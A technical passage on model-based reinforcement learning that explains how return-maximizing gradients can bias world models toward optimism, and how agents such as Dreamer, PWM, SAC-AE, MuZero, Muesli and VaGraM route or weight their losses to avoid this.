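The model overestimates the probability of every outcome that is better than its average and underestimates the probability of every outcome that is worse. It overestimates the expected value by $\alpha$ times the variance of the outcomes' values, so the bias is largest where the stakes are high and the result is uncertain. Firm evidence can limit this bias. If the gamble had never paid off in the data, the objective would be $\alpha q + \log(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 0$ for any $\alpha$ up to 1.

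### What sets the size of the bias

In practice, the gamble is only one of many situations in the agent's record. Suppose $n$ of the $N$ recorded transitions are gambles, and an imagined sequence includes the gamble $m$ times on average. If training averages the log-likelihoods over the whole record, the part of the objective that depends on $q$ is

$$\alpha\, m\, q + \frac{n}{N}\big[0.2\log q + 0.8\log(1-q)\big]$$

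Dividing by $n/N$ gives the earlier objective, with $\alpha$ replaced by an effective weight of $\alpha m N/n$. If every imagined sequence includes the gamble but only one in a hundred recorded transitions does, even an $\alpha$ of 0.01 gives an effective weight of 1. In that case $q$ settles at 0.447, and the agent gambles.

Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on $q$ as multiplying $\alpha$ by 10, so a weight that is mild in one task can be extreme in another. Rigter and colleagues use the same gradient with its sign reversed, and they normalize the advantages for this reason.

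More data reduces the bias if the program sums the log-likelihoods, because the effective weight is then $\alpha m/n$, which shrinks as the agent records more gambles. With $\alpha = 10$ and $m = 1$, $q$ is 0.447 after ten recorded gambles and 0.217 after a hundred. If the program averages the log-likelihoods instead, adding more data in the same mix leaves $n/N$ unchanged, so the bias stays the same.

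The policy determines $m$, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose the data term has its original weight, $\alpha$ is 1, and the agent imagines its preferred option 90% of the time and the other 10%. If it starts out preferring the safe option, the effective weight on the gamble is 0.1, $q$ settles at 0.217, and the agent still prefers the safe option. If it starts out preferring the gamble, the effective weight is 0.9, $q$ settles at 0.419, and it still prefers the gamble. The same data and $\alpha$ therefore support two different self-sustaining beliefs.

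If the record contains no gambles, only $\alpha m q$ remains. Any positive $\alpha$ then drives $q$ to 1, as long as the policy sometimes takes the gamble in imagined rollouts and no other data constrain $q$. A smaller $\alpha$ slows the drift but does not change where it ends. Neural networks share parameters between situations, so data about similar choices may limit the rise in $q$, but training on one situation can also spread the bias to another.

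Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect of missing data using the opposite gradient, which lowers predicted return. In their example, actions range from −1 to 1, but the data cover only −0.3 to 0.3. A model trained on likelihood alone extrapolated that an action near 1 led to the best outcome, and the policy chose it. After 15 rounds of training with a weight of 0.03 on lowering return, the model still fit the data but predicted poor outcomes for the actions it had never seen. A return-maximizing gradient would instead make the model predict good outcomes for those actions.

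An agent that keeps acting can correct a false belief about the gamble, because the belief leads it to gamble and record the losses, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset can't. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that in this offline setting, optimizing the model solely for imagined return can pull it away from the true dynamics and mislead the policy.

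### Inflated rewards

The reward model has stayed fixed so far. If training also changes its parameters $\psi$ to raise predicted return, the gradient is simpler, because predicted rewards are part of the return itself:

$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\nabla_\psi\,\hat r_\psi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Schulman and colleagues give a general formula that covers both cases, with one term for parameters that affect the probabilities of outcomes and another for parameters that directly affect the value of those outcomes. If each state-action pair has its own predicted reward, the return-maximizing gradient raises that reward for every pair the policy visits in imagined rollouts, and raises it most for pairs visited early and often.

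Let $\rho$ be the gamble's predicted average payoff, fitted by squared error. Maximizing $\alpha\rho - (\rho - 0.2)^2$ gives $\rho = 0.2 + \alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 1$ the agent predicts 0.7, and with $\alpha = 10$ it predicts 5.2, although the gamble never pays more than 1. Unlike a win probability, which can't exceed 1, a predicted reward has no upper limit unless the designer builds one in.

Reward inflation doesn't require uncertainty, so it also affects the safe option. If the agent imagines both options equally often and has the same amount of data on each, both predictions rise by $\alpha/2$ and it still chooses correctly. Its choice can change if the inflation is uneven, for example because it has less data on the gamble. When a model instead samples the reward along with the next state, as in *RAMBO-RL*, the log-derivative formula applies to the reward too.

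### Weighting prediction errors instead

Designers can also use reward or the policy to decide which predictions matter most. Rigter and colleagues mention earlier methods that reweight the model's loss to make it accurate in the situations the policy produces. For the gamble, this means multiplying the data term by a positive weight $w$:

$$w\,\big[0.2\log q + 0.8\log(1-q)\big]$$

The maximum is at $q = 0.2$ for every $w$. When the weight is large, training corrects errors about the gamble more strongly, but it does not make winning look more likely.

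This holds only if the model is flexible enough to predict each situation separately. If the encoder merges this gamble with another that wins 60% of the time, the model must use one value of $q$ for both. That value settles at 0.4 when the two gambles have equal weight and at 0.5 when the 60% gamble has three times the weight of the other.

The weight must also be independent of the outcome. If wins count twice as much as losses, training maximizes $0.4\log q + 0.8\log(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1/3$, and the agent takes the gamble. Every target is an observed outcome and training never computes a gradient of return, yet the model becomes biased toward good outcomes because the loss is no longer lowest at the true probability. Conditioning on success also favours good outcomes, and Levine (2018) shows in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that it produces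 optimistic value estimates when outcomes are random. The log-derivative gradient also weights outcomes by their returns, but the model generates those outcomes.

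## Keeping the policy's gradient out of the model in working agents

Around 1990, Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart, and separately Jürgen Schmidhuber, worked with pairs of neural networks in which a controller chose actions and a forward model predicted their results. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, describe Schmidhuber's model as a module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. When the controller missed its target, the error passed back through the forward model to the controller's weights, because a program cannot differentiate the real world. The forward model's weights stayed fixed during that pass and changed only in response to prediction errors. Most current agents with learned models separate the training in the same way, although their designers rarely present this as protection against overly optimistic predictions.

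### Passing through the model or landing on it

Suppose again that the robot is 30 metres from the loading bay and that the value of a state is minus the remaining distance. The policy now chooses the size $a$ of a single command, and the model predicts that the command moves the robot $ka$ metres. Predicted return is $J = ka - 30$, which has two derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = k, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial k} = a$$

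The derivative with respect to $a$ passes through the model, because it depends on $k$, but it changes only the command. The derivative with respect to $k$ changes the model itself. With $k = 1$ and $a = 2$, predicted return is −28. A step of size 0.1 on the command raises $a$ to 2.1 and predicted return to −27.9. The same step size on the model raises $k$ to 1.2 and predicted return to −27.6. Changing the model raises predicted return more, although it does not move the robot.

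In a neural network, the two gradients share their first factor:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{\partial J}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial s'}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \nabla_\phi J = \frac{\partial J}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial s'}{\partial \phi}$$

A stop-gradient around the predicted state $s'$ would remove both, and a policy that learns by the pathwise method would then learn nothing from the predicted state. The engineer has to let the gradient pass through $s'$ without using it to update $\phi$. To do this, the engineer can compute the gradient for $\theta$ alone, treat $\phi$ as a constant during the policy update, or give $\phi$ its own optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes. The log-derivative method does not need a gradient through $s'$, so a stop-gradient on the imagined states does no harm there.

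### The Dreamer agents

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, introduced Dreamer, an agent that learns control tasks from camera images. One round of its training has four steps:

1. The program draws 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps each. It updates the world model so that the encoded states allow it to reconstruct the images, predict the rewards and predict the next state.
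2. Starting from the encoded states, the policy acts inside the model for 15 imagined steps. The reward model and value function turn each imagined sequence into estimates of return.
3. The program backpropagates these estimates through the values, rewards, imagined states and actions, and updates the policy to raise them.
4. It updates the value function to match the same estimates, with a stop-gradient around them.

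The following table shows where each loss goes, with $\psi$ for the reward model's parameters and $w$ for the value function's.

| Loss | Encoder and transition model ($\phi$) | Reward model ($\psi$) | Value function ($w$) | Policy ($\theta$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | Updated | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Next-state prediction | Updated | Not used | Not used | Not used |
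| Reward prediction | Updated | Updated | Not used | Not used |
| Value loss in imagination | Used, unchanged | Used, unchanged | Updated | Used, unchanged |
| Policy loss in imagination | Gradient passes through | Gradient passes through | Gradient passes through | Updated |

Hafner and colleagues keep the world model fixed while the agent learns behaviour, but they don't give a reason or compare this with the alternative. Their agent averaged a score of 823 on 20 tasks after 5 million steps, while the best agent without a model averaged 786 after 100 million.

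*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DreamerV2, states that policy and value gradients do not affect the world model's representations because the model is fixed during behaviour learning. DreamerV2's policy loss can combine the log-derivative method, which the paper calls Reinforce, with backpropagation through the model. Reinforce worked substantially better on Atari games and backpropagation substantially better on continuous control, so Hafner and colleagues used only the better method in each domain. Neither method updates the world model's parameters $\phi$. They also argue that the agent's success demonstrates the model's accuracy, since the policy learned only inside a separately trained model. *Disentangled World Models* (2025) uses the same kind of mixed loss and also leaves the world model unchanged during behaviour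 learning.

DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for every kind of action, so its policy loss no longer relies on gradients through the transition model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simplified form of this loss, where $\text{sg}$ marks a stop-gradient and $G_t$ is the predicted return:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}\big(G_t - \hat v(s_t)\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

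In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train the critic on recorded sequences with observed rewards as well as on imagined sequences. The recorded sequences have a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the imagined ones. The value function therefore learns partly from data that the model did not generate.

An ablation of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks compared two variants. One stopped the gradients of reward and value prediction from shaping the model's representations, and the other stopped the gradients of image reconstruction. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. The experiment implies that errors in value prediction help shape DreamerV3's representations, but those errors come from fitting a target. Neither variant let the actor's gradient into the model, so the ablation did not test the effect of keeping it out.

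Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), comes closer to testing the alternative because one large transformer supports both its predictions and its policy. The agent first learns to predict video from actions, then to imitate recorded behaviour and predict rewards. In the last phase it practises in imagination, and training updates only the policy and value heads, small networks that read the transformer's output.

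According to a footnote, fine-tuning the whole transformer in this phase brings small additional benefits but takes more computation. The losses for dynamics, imitation and reward prediction must then stay on to preserve those functions. The stated reason for freezing the transformer is therefore mainly to save computation. This also indicates that reinforcement learning can update a shared network without ruining the agent if predictive losses continue to constrain the network. But the model could have a small optimistic bias even if the agent scores better, and the footnote gives no figures on the model's predictions.

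### Planning with TD-MPC2, PWM and Dream-MPC

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) explains that the world model in TD-MPC2, a widely used agent for continuous control, learns from the next encoded state, the reward and temporal-difference errors rather than from image reconstruction. At each decision, a planner samples many action sequences, scores them in the model and refines the best ones without using gradients. The policy only provides a starting point for this search. According to *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2025), the policy learns from the gradient of $Q(s,a)$ with respect to its parameters $\theta$, which passes through the value function and the action but not the transition model.

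PWM uses the same world-model design but sends the policy's gradient through the transition model. Training starts with recorded data and the following loss, where $z_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state, $E_\phi$ the encoder and CE the cross-entropy between predicted and observed rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\Big(\big\|z_{t+1} - \text{sg}(E_\phi(s_{t+1}))\big\|^2 + \text{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t)\Big)\right]$$

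The program then trains a separate policy for each task by backpropagating predicted return through the model to $\theta$, which takes less than ten minutes per task. Georgiev and colleagues describe training the encoder, transition model and reward model as supervised problems with fixed targets, although the next-state target comes from an encoder that is also being trained.

PWM keeps the policy's gradient out of the model on the grounds that decoupling the supervised and reinforcement learning objectives makes training more stable and efficient and leads to higher rewards. In a test with 80 tasks, PWM earned up to 27% more reward than TD-MPC2. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of decoupling, because the two methods differ in how the policy learns and whether the agent plans before acting.

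A toy experiment in the same paper shows why a designer might want to train the model with the policy's loss. The task is to find the best angle for throwing a ball near a wall, and the true distance function has a sudden jump. Gradient-based search on the true function ended 16.85 short of the best result. With a learned model whose error was 0.71, it ended 16.05 short, but with a smoother model whose error was 1.13, it ended only 3.47 short. A policy that learns by backpropagation through the model depends on the model's slopes, but a predictive loss fits only its outputs. PWM improves the slopes by regularizing the model, so it does not need reward to adjust them.

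Dream-MPC applies the gradient at the moment of decision and changes no weights at all. The policy proposes five action sequences, each three steps long, and the program adjusts the actions themselves:

$$a_{t:t+H} \leftarrow a_{t:t+H} + \eta\,\nabla_a J$$

Dream-MPC then executes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. This takes 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's planner. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* did the reverse, holding the imagined actions fixed and using the planning gradient to update the model. Dream-MPC can still choose actions whose value it overestimates, so Spieler and Behnke subtract a penalty where the estimates of several value functions differ.

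### The critic and the shared encoder

The same routing problem arises in agents without a transition model. Soft actor-critic, or SAC, learns a value function $Q_w(s,a)$ from recorded transitions and a policy that seeks high values while keeping its actions varied. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) gives its policy loss, written here with $\kappa$ for the weight on variety:

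$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\kappa \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - Q_w(s,a)\big]$$

The loss falls if the policy chooses better actions, but it also falls if $Q_w$ rises for the same actions. If the policy's optimizer could change $w$, it would inflate the critic's estimates, just as a return-maximizing gradient inflates a reward model's estimates. The actor's update therefore must not change $w$.

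Excluding $w$ is harder when actor and critic share an image encoder, because the encoder's parameters belong to both. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of letting the actor's gradient reach these shared parameters, using six simulated control tasks and ten random seeds.

They first trained the encoder only to reconstruct images, alternating with updates to the actor and critic. This helped, but the agent still scored lower than one that received the true positions and speeds of the simulated body. They then let the reconstruction, critic and actor losses all update the encoder. Training became unstable, and the agent did worse than the one with separate updates. They traced the instability to random noise in the encoder's output and to the actor's gradient. Blocking the actor's gradient improved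 results considerably.

The final agent, SAC-AE, has a noise-free encoder that learns from reconstruction and the critic. It matched leading model-based agents on these tasks. Blocking the actor's gradient meant that the encoder received its learning signal more slowly, so Yarats and colleagues made the delayed copy of the encoder update faster than the rest of the delayed value network.

They explain the harm as a moving target. Updating the encoder to improve the policy also changes the value function against which the program judges the policy. The loss suggests that the change may also have a direction. In theory, SAC moves the policy toward a distribution proportional to $\exp(Q/\kappa)$, and the full objective is

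$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\kappa\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - Q_w(s,a)\big] + \kappa\log Z(s)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Programs leave out the last term because it does not depend on the policy. It does depend on the encoder, however. If a change in the encoder raises the value of every action by 1, the target distribution stays the same and so does the full objective, but the practical loss falls by 1. The actor's gradient can therefore favour an encoder that makes every image look like a valuable state, which is Byrnes's report card again.

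The experiment compared task scores, not value estimates, so it shows that the leak hurt performance but not whether the leak produced wishful thinking. The critic and reconstruction losses would also have worked against that effect.

Other researchers quickly adopted the fix, and *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* calls it standard practice in most later papers. *CCLF* (2022), for instance, detaches the encoder during the actor's update, so only the critic's loss and a contrastive loss, which compares images, can change the shared layers.

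### Frozen and parallel models in 2026

Trials on robot hardware are slow and expensive, which is a practical reason to train policies inside a model. In *Physical Canvas*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts camera images and touch-sensor readings. The policy practises in this model, a frozen reward model estimates whether each attempt succeeded, and training makes the actions from better attempts more likely. The world model is also frozen. This training raised the average success rate of a robot policy called π0.5 on four real tasks from 59.1% to 70.8%. Xing and colleagues do not explain why they froze the world model or compare it with one that kept learning from the policy's reward.

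The paper is more explicit about an earlier stage, in which reward models do train the world model. One reward model judges whether a predicted image shows a completed task. Training matches this judgment to what happened in the recorded trial, which the paper contrasts with "forcing every prediction toward success". This state supervision raised the average correlation between success rates in the model and on the real robot from 0.602 to 0.885.

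Gradients that maximize two other scores do update the world model's weights. These scores measure whether the scene stays consistent and touch agrees with vision, so raising them does not directly favour successful outcomes. The model could still learn to score well without predicting accurately, and the researchers keep the original predictive loss during this stage.

A frozen model becomes outdated as the policy reaches new situations. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates the model in parallel with the policy. Its agent solves household and science tasks in text environments, where the only reward comes at the end. At each step the policy proposes four actions and executes one. The world model predicts what each distinct action would lead to, and the critic estimates the chance of success from there. Comparing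 these estimates helps train the policy, and their average helps train the critic.

The program computes all the predictions without gradients, so neither the policy's loss nor the critic's can update the world model through them. The policy, critic and world model share a frozen language model, but each has its own small set of trainable weights. The world model learns only from executed transitions, whether or not the attempt succeeded, so its targets come from real outcomes. With a comparable number of real steps, the agent's success rate on the household tasks was 87.5%, compared with 63.5% for the standard method.

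The separate model still made many mistakes. In a preliminary test, a similar model exactly predicted 99.7% of held-out observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Gao and colleagues therefore give a comparison more weight if earlier comparisons with similar margins agreed with real outcomes.

In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the game Flappy Bird by likelihood alone, without any reward signal. They then froze the model and fitted predictors of reward and game endings to its internal features. A planner using this model reached the cutoff of 100 pipes in all ten test games.

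The separation is common practice, but that is weak evidence for Byrnes's claim. The designers who give reasons mostly mention stability, computing requirements or the reuse of data. In the two most direct comparisons, the actor's gradient hurt a shared encoder in SAC-AE, while fine-tuning the full network helped Dreamer 4 slightly when its predictive losses stayed on.

### How the separation fails in code

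The policy's gradient most obviously reaches the model through shared layers. If the policy reads the encoder's output, its loss changes the encoder unless the program puts a stop-gradient on the state. A gradient that arrives through predicted values or imagined states has a built-in bias toward good outcomes, whereas one that arrives only through the policy's choice of action changes the model's predictions as a side effect, without that bias. Even when the transition model is frozen, the gradient can reach the encoder through the starting state of an imagined sequence, which is easy to overlook.

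A single optimizer for the whole agent lets the policy's gradient reach more of the model. If the program updates every parameter to lower the sum of the predictive and policy losses, and the policy loss is minus the predicted return, then the sum is the objective from the gamble example, and the weight on the policy loss is the optimism weight $\alpha$.

Separate optimizers do not always keep the policy's gradient out of the model. In PyTorch, backpropagation computes a gradient for every trainable parameter it reaches and adds it to any gradient already stored for that parameter. The policy's optimizer may change only the policy's parameters $\theta$, but backpropagation can still store the policy's gradient for the model's parameters $\phi$. Unless the program clears that gradient, the next model update will apply it along with the gradient of the prediction error.

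A missing stop-gradient can make the model's predicted returns too high or too low. Around a value target, it produces the residual updates described earlier, which can cause either error. In DreamerV3's policy loss, an action with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, so its term is $0.69\,(G_t - \hat v(s_t))$. Without the stop-gradient, and with $\phi$ open to updates, training can lower this term by lowering the predicted return $G_t$, which makes the model pessimistic. The original Dreamer's policy loss is minus the predicted return, so letting its gradient update the model makes the model optimistic. With continuous actions, the log-probability can be positive, and the effect in DreamerV3's loss then reverses.

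An engineer can catch many of these errors by saving a copy of the model's parameters $\phi$, running one policy update and checking that $\phi$ has not changed. This check misses stored gradients, so the engineer also has to confirm that the program clears them before the next model update.

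## Letting rewards and values decide what the model must get right

A world model can lead to poor decisions even if the policy's gradient never reaches it. Suppose the warehouse robot's camera sees flickering reflections on a polished floor. A loss that counts every pixel equally may fall further when the model learns to predict the reflections than when it learns to predict a slipping parcel. This is objective mismatch, in which the model with the highest likelihood is not the best for earning reward. One remedy is to use reward or value to set how much each error counts, while still checking predictions against observed outcomes.

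### Accurate models that control badly

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* named the problem and measured it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a "half cheetah" run. The researchers trained 1,000 models for the cart and 2,400 for the cheetah, and compared each model's log-likelihood with the reward a planner earned with it. The planner tended to earn more with models that had higher likelihood on data from expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread across the whole state space.

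They also took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and deliberately made it worse. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood fell. The reward dropped to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly, so validation loss would have ranked the damaged model above the original.

The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the relationship between model learning and policy performance highly nuanced. Some studies find that performance improves less and less as the model becomes more accurate, yet in Bayesian theory, learning from one-step transitions is optimal. The mismatch between predictive accuracy and return should matter most when the model is too small, or its data too scarce, to get everything right.

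*Objective Mismatch* tried giving more weight to transitions near an expert's path. This helped on small datasets, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. The agent can instead use a value function that it learns itself.

### Scoring a model by value

Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware model learning in 2017. It penalizes a wrong prediction only to the extent that the error changes the estimated value of what comes next. Their version guards against the worst case over a whole set of value functions, which is hard to compute with neural networks. Farahmand's 2018 version, IterVAML, uses the agent's current value function instead:

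$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[\hat v(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim p_\phi}[\hat v(\hat s')]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the environment's true transition distribution, for which training substitutes the recorded next states. Suppose a command always takes the robot to a spot in aisle 3 with a value of 0.8, and three models predict the result:

| Model | Predicted position | Squared position error (m²) | Predicted value | Value-aware loss |
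|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The correct spot in aisle 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | Aisle 4, 5 metres away | 25 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | The edge of a ramp, 0.1 metres away | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Models A and B predict different states with the same value, so a planner that uses only values would treat the two models alike. Model C predicts the position almost correctly but would mislead the planner.

The loss does not favour high values. Predicting a state worth 1.0 costs 0.04, and so does predicting one worth 0.6. The gradient shows why. If the model predicts a single next state $\hat s' = f_\phi(s,a)$, gradient descent moves $\phi$ in the direction

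$$2\,\big[\hat v(s') - \hat v(\hat s')\big]\,\frac{\partial \hat v}{\partial \hat s'}\,\frac{\partial f_\phi}{\partial \phi}$$

The two derivatives also appear in the pathwise gradient that maximizes predicted return, where a positive constant multiplies them, so the update always pushes toward higher value. Here the multiplier is the value of the observed state minus the value of the predicted one, so the update raises the predicted value when it is too low, lowers it when it is too high and stops when the two agree. The value function $\hat v$ must stay fixed during the update, because the loss would also fall to zero if $\hat v$ became the same for every state.

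Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a definition. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in those sets satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_\phi}[v(s')]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[v(s')]\big]$$

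in every state. Their loss adds up the differences between the two sides.

Enlarging either set rules out more models until only the true one remains, but this can take many value functions. With 20 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 1,520 degrees of freedom. After a model matches five independent value functions under every action, the bound that Grimm and colleagues derive still allows up to 1,200. A value-equivalent model can therefore be wrong about states in ways that do not affect the chosen functions.

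The guarantee does not extend to new value functions. If the robot finds a wet floor in aisle 4 and lowers that aisle's value to 0.4, model B undervalues the command by 0.4. If aisle 4 had turned out better than expected, model B would overvalue the command.

Grimm and colleagues also proved that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. They compared the two approaches on three small tasks, using data from random actions and fitting the reward model to observed rewards in both cases. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had limited capacity.

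### VaGraM's weights

In larger problems, value-aware losses have often done worse than plain likelihood. *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to value functions being unreliable far from the recorded data. A model can lower its loss by predicting a state unlike any the agent has visited, if the value function happens to assign that state the right value. When the value function later changes, the model may remain stuck making such predictions, or training may diverge.

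Their method, VaGraM, evaluates the value function only at observed states. Let $e_j$ be the model's error in the $j$th number of the next state, and $g_j$ the slope of the value function in that direction at the observed next state. For small errors, the resulting value error is about $\sum_j g_j e_j$. Squaring this sum would let errors cancel: with slopes of 2 and 1 and errors of 1 and −2, the sum is zero. VaGraM therefore squares each term separately, which gives 8 in this example:

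$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VaGraM}}(\phi) = \sum_{(s,a,s')\in D}\;\sum_j g_j^2\, e_j^2$$

This is squared error with a weight on each part of the state. The slopes are squared, so the weight depends on how steeply value changes, not on whether it rises or falls.

On a web page about VaGraM, Voelcker and colleagues describe tests with a simulated hopping robot. As they shrank the model, the agent trained by likelihood quickly got worse, while the VaGraM agent stayed stable. When they added 15 irrelevant numbers to the state, the likelihood agent did no better than random, but the VaGraM agent could still stand and move forward a little.

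When outcomes are random, the slopes depend on which outcome occurred, so the weights can introduce a bias, as counting a gamble's wins twice did. Suppose a command is equally likely to leave the robot at the loading bay or ten steps away, and the model must predict a single distance. If a delivery brings a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value at distance $d$ is $0.9^d$, which is steepest at the bay. VaGraM therefore weights the outcome at the bay about eight times as heavily as the other. The model settles on a distance of 1.1 steps, which gives a value of 0.89, although the true average value is 0.67. If the robot instead crashed at the bay for a reward of −1, the weights would be the same, and the predicted value would be −0.89 although the true average is −0.67.

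VaGraM can make a model too optimistic near rewards and too pessimistic near penalties. Its derivation assumes little randomness in transitions, which keeps the value function's slope similar across outcomes and this bias small.

*Policy-shaped prediction*, by Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, extends the weighting to camera images. It computes how strongly each pixel affects the policy's action, averages the result over each object in the image, and weights the reconstruction error by that average. A small uniform weight keeps the model from ignoring the rest of the image. In one test, a complicated background changed predictably with the agent's last action and the time. DreamerV3 reproduced the background accurately but not the running cheetah in front of it. The new method was about twice as robust to such distractions. It uses a gradient of the policy only to set the weights, and the target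 is still the observed image.

### The MuZero and Muesli losses

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which matched the superhuman program AlphaZero at the three board games without knowing their rules. MuZero encodes what it has observed as a hidden state and predicts how that state changes with each action. From each hidden state it also predicts a reward, a value and a policy. To choose a move, it runs a tree search through the model, visiting promising actions more often. The search returns an estimated value and a recommended policy $\pi^{\text{search}}$ based on how often it visited each action.

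For training, the program takes a recorded game, runs the model through five actions that the agent really took, and compares the predictions with what followed:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r\big(r_{t+k},\, \hat r^{\,k}\big) + \ell^v\big(z_{t+k},\, \hat v^{\,k}\big) + \ell^p\big(\pi^{\text{search}}_{t+k},\, \hat\pi^{\,k}\big)\Big] + c\,\|\Theta\|^2$$

The hats mark the model's predictions after $k$ steps, $z$ is the value target, and the last term keeps the network's parameters $\Theta$ small. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) notes that this loss trains all the components jointly.

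Muesli, the agent in the self-consistency experiments, has a similar model but does not need a deep search. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, train its policy with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat A(s,a)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{target}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The advantage $\hat A$ estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The target policy multiplies each action's previous probability by $\exp(\hat A)$, with $\hat A$ clipped to between −1 and 1, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The program estimates $\hat A$ for this target by looking one step ahead in the model. Further losses train the model's predictions of rewards, values and policies.

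| Loss term | Target | Type of target |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, reward | Reward received | Observed |
| MuZero, value in board games | Final result of the game | Observed |
| MuZero, value in Atari | Ten rewards received, plus the search's value estimate | Bootstrapped from search |
| MuZero, policy | Share of search visits to each action | Produced by search |
| Muesli, reward | Reward received | Observed |
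| Muesli, value | Estimated value of the state reached | Bootstrapped |
| Muesli, policy predicted by the model | Previous policy, adjusted by one-step look-ahead | Computed from the model's estimates |
| Muesli, advantage term | None, since training raises estimated return | Return-maximizing for the policy |

MuZero searches for actions with high predicted return, but its loss treats the search result as a fixed target. Training changes the predicted policy to match that result and does not directly raise the predicted reward or value of the chosen action.

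Muesli's advantage term, by contrast, does maximize return, and its gradient can reach part of the model. The model takes its input from a hidden layer of the policy network, so both the policy's loss and the model's losses train the layers up to that point. However, if the program treats the advantages as constants, training cannot lower the policy's loss by inflating them. Clipping the advantages also limits how far an inflated estimate can distort the target policy, since an advantage of 100 has the same effect as an advantage of 1.

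Hessel and colleagues identify another source of optimism in updates that use $\exp(\hat A)$. Computing $\hat A$ from noisy sampled returns would make risky actions look too good. An action that returns 0 or 2 with equal probability would get an average weight of 4.2, while one that always returns 1 would get 2.7, even though both return 1 on average. Muesli avoids this by computing the advantages in its target policy from the model's average estimates.

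Muesli reached a median score of 1,041% of human performance on 57 Atari games, close to the 1,047% of a later MuZero version. Its score fell when the model learned to predict only rewards and values, so the policy targets also helped.

### False about the world without favouring reward

No term in MuZero's loss requires its hidden states to correspond to real positions. Its search can continue past the end of a game, and the model is trained to keep predicting the same value there. These predictions are for positions that don't exist, but they don't harm the choice of move or make winning look more likely. In Go, planning with MuZero's learned model worked as well as planning with a perfect simulator, even when the search ran for 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training.

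A bias toward reward is more likely to enter through the value targets. In board games, these targets are the actual game results. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues add ten observed rewards to the search's estimate of the value that follows. They use a discount factor of 0.997, so an error of 1 in that estimate still adds 0.97 to the target. The search also visits actions with high estimates more often, so when the estimates contain random errors, its average tends to include more of the errors that are too high. The model then learns to match this inflated value, so its value predictions may drift from observed rewards even though its reward predictions stay tied to them.

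### Random outcomes and the 2025 correction

MuZero's model is deterministic, so it predicts one next state for each action. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that sample from several possible next states instead. It proves that the usual sampled losses are uncalibrated for these models, meaning that a wrong model can get the best score even when the correct one is available.

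The corridor example shows the problem. A parcel gets through with probability 0.2, which leads to a state worth 1, and otherwise the robot ends in a state worth 0. The model gives success a probability $q$. Training samples one outcome from the model, takes one from the record and squares the difference in value. On average, this gives

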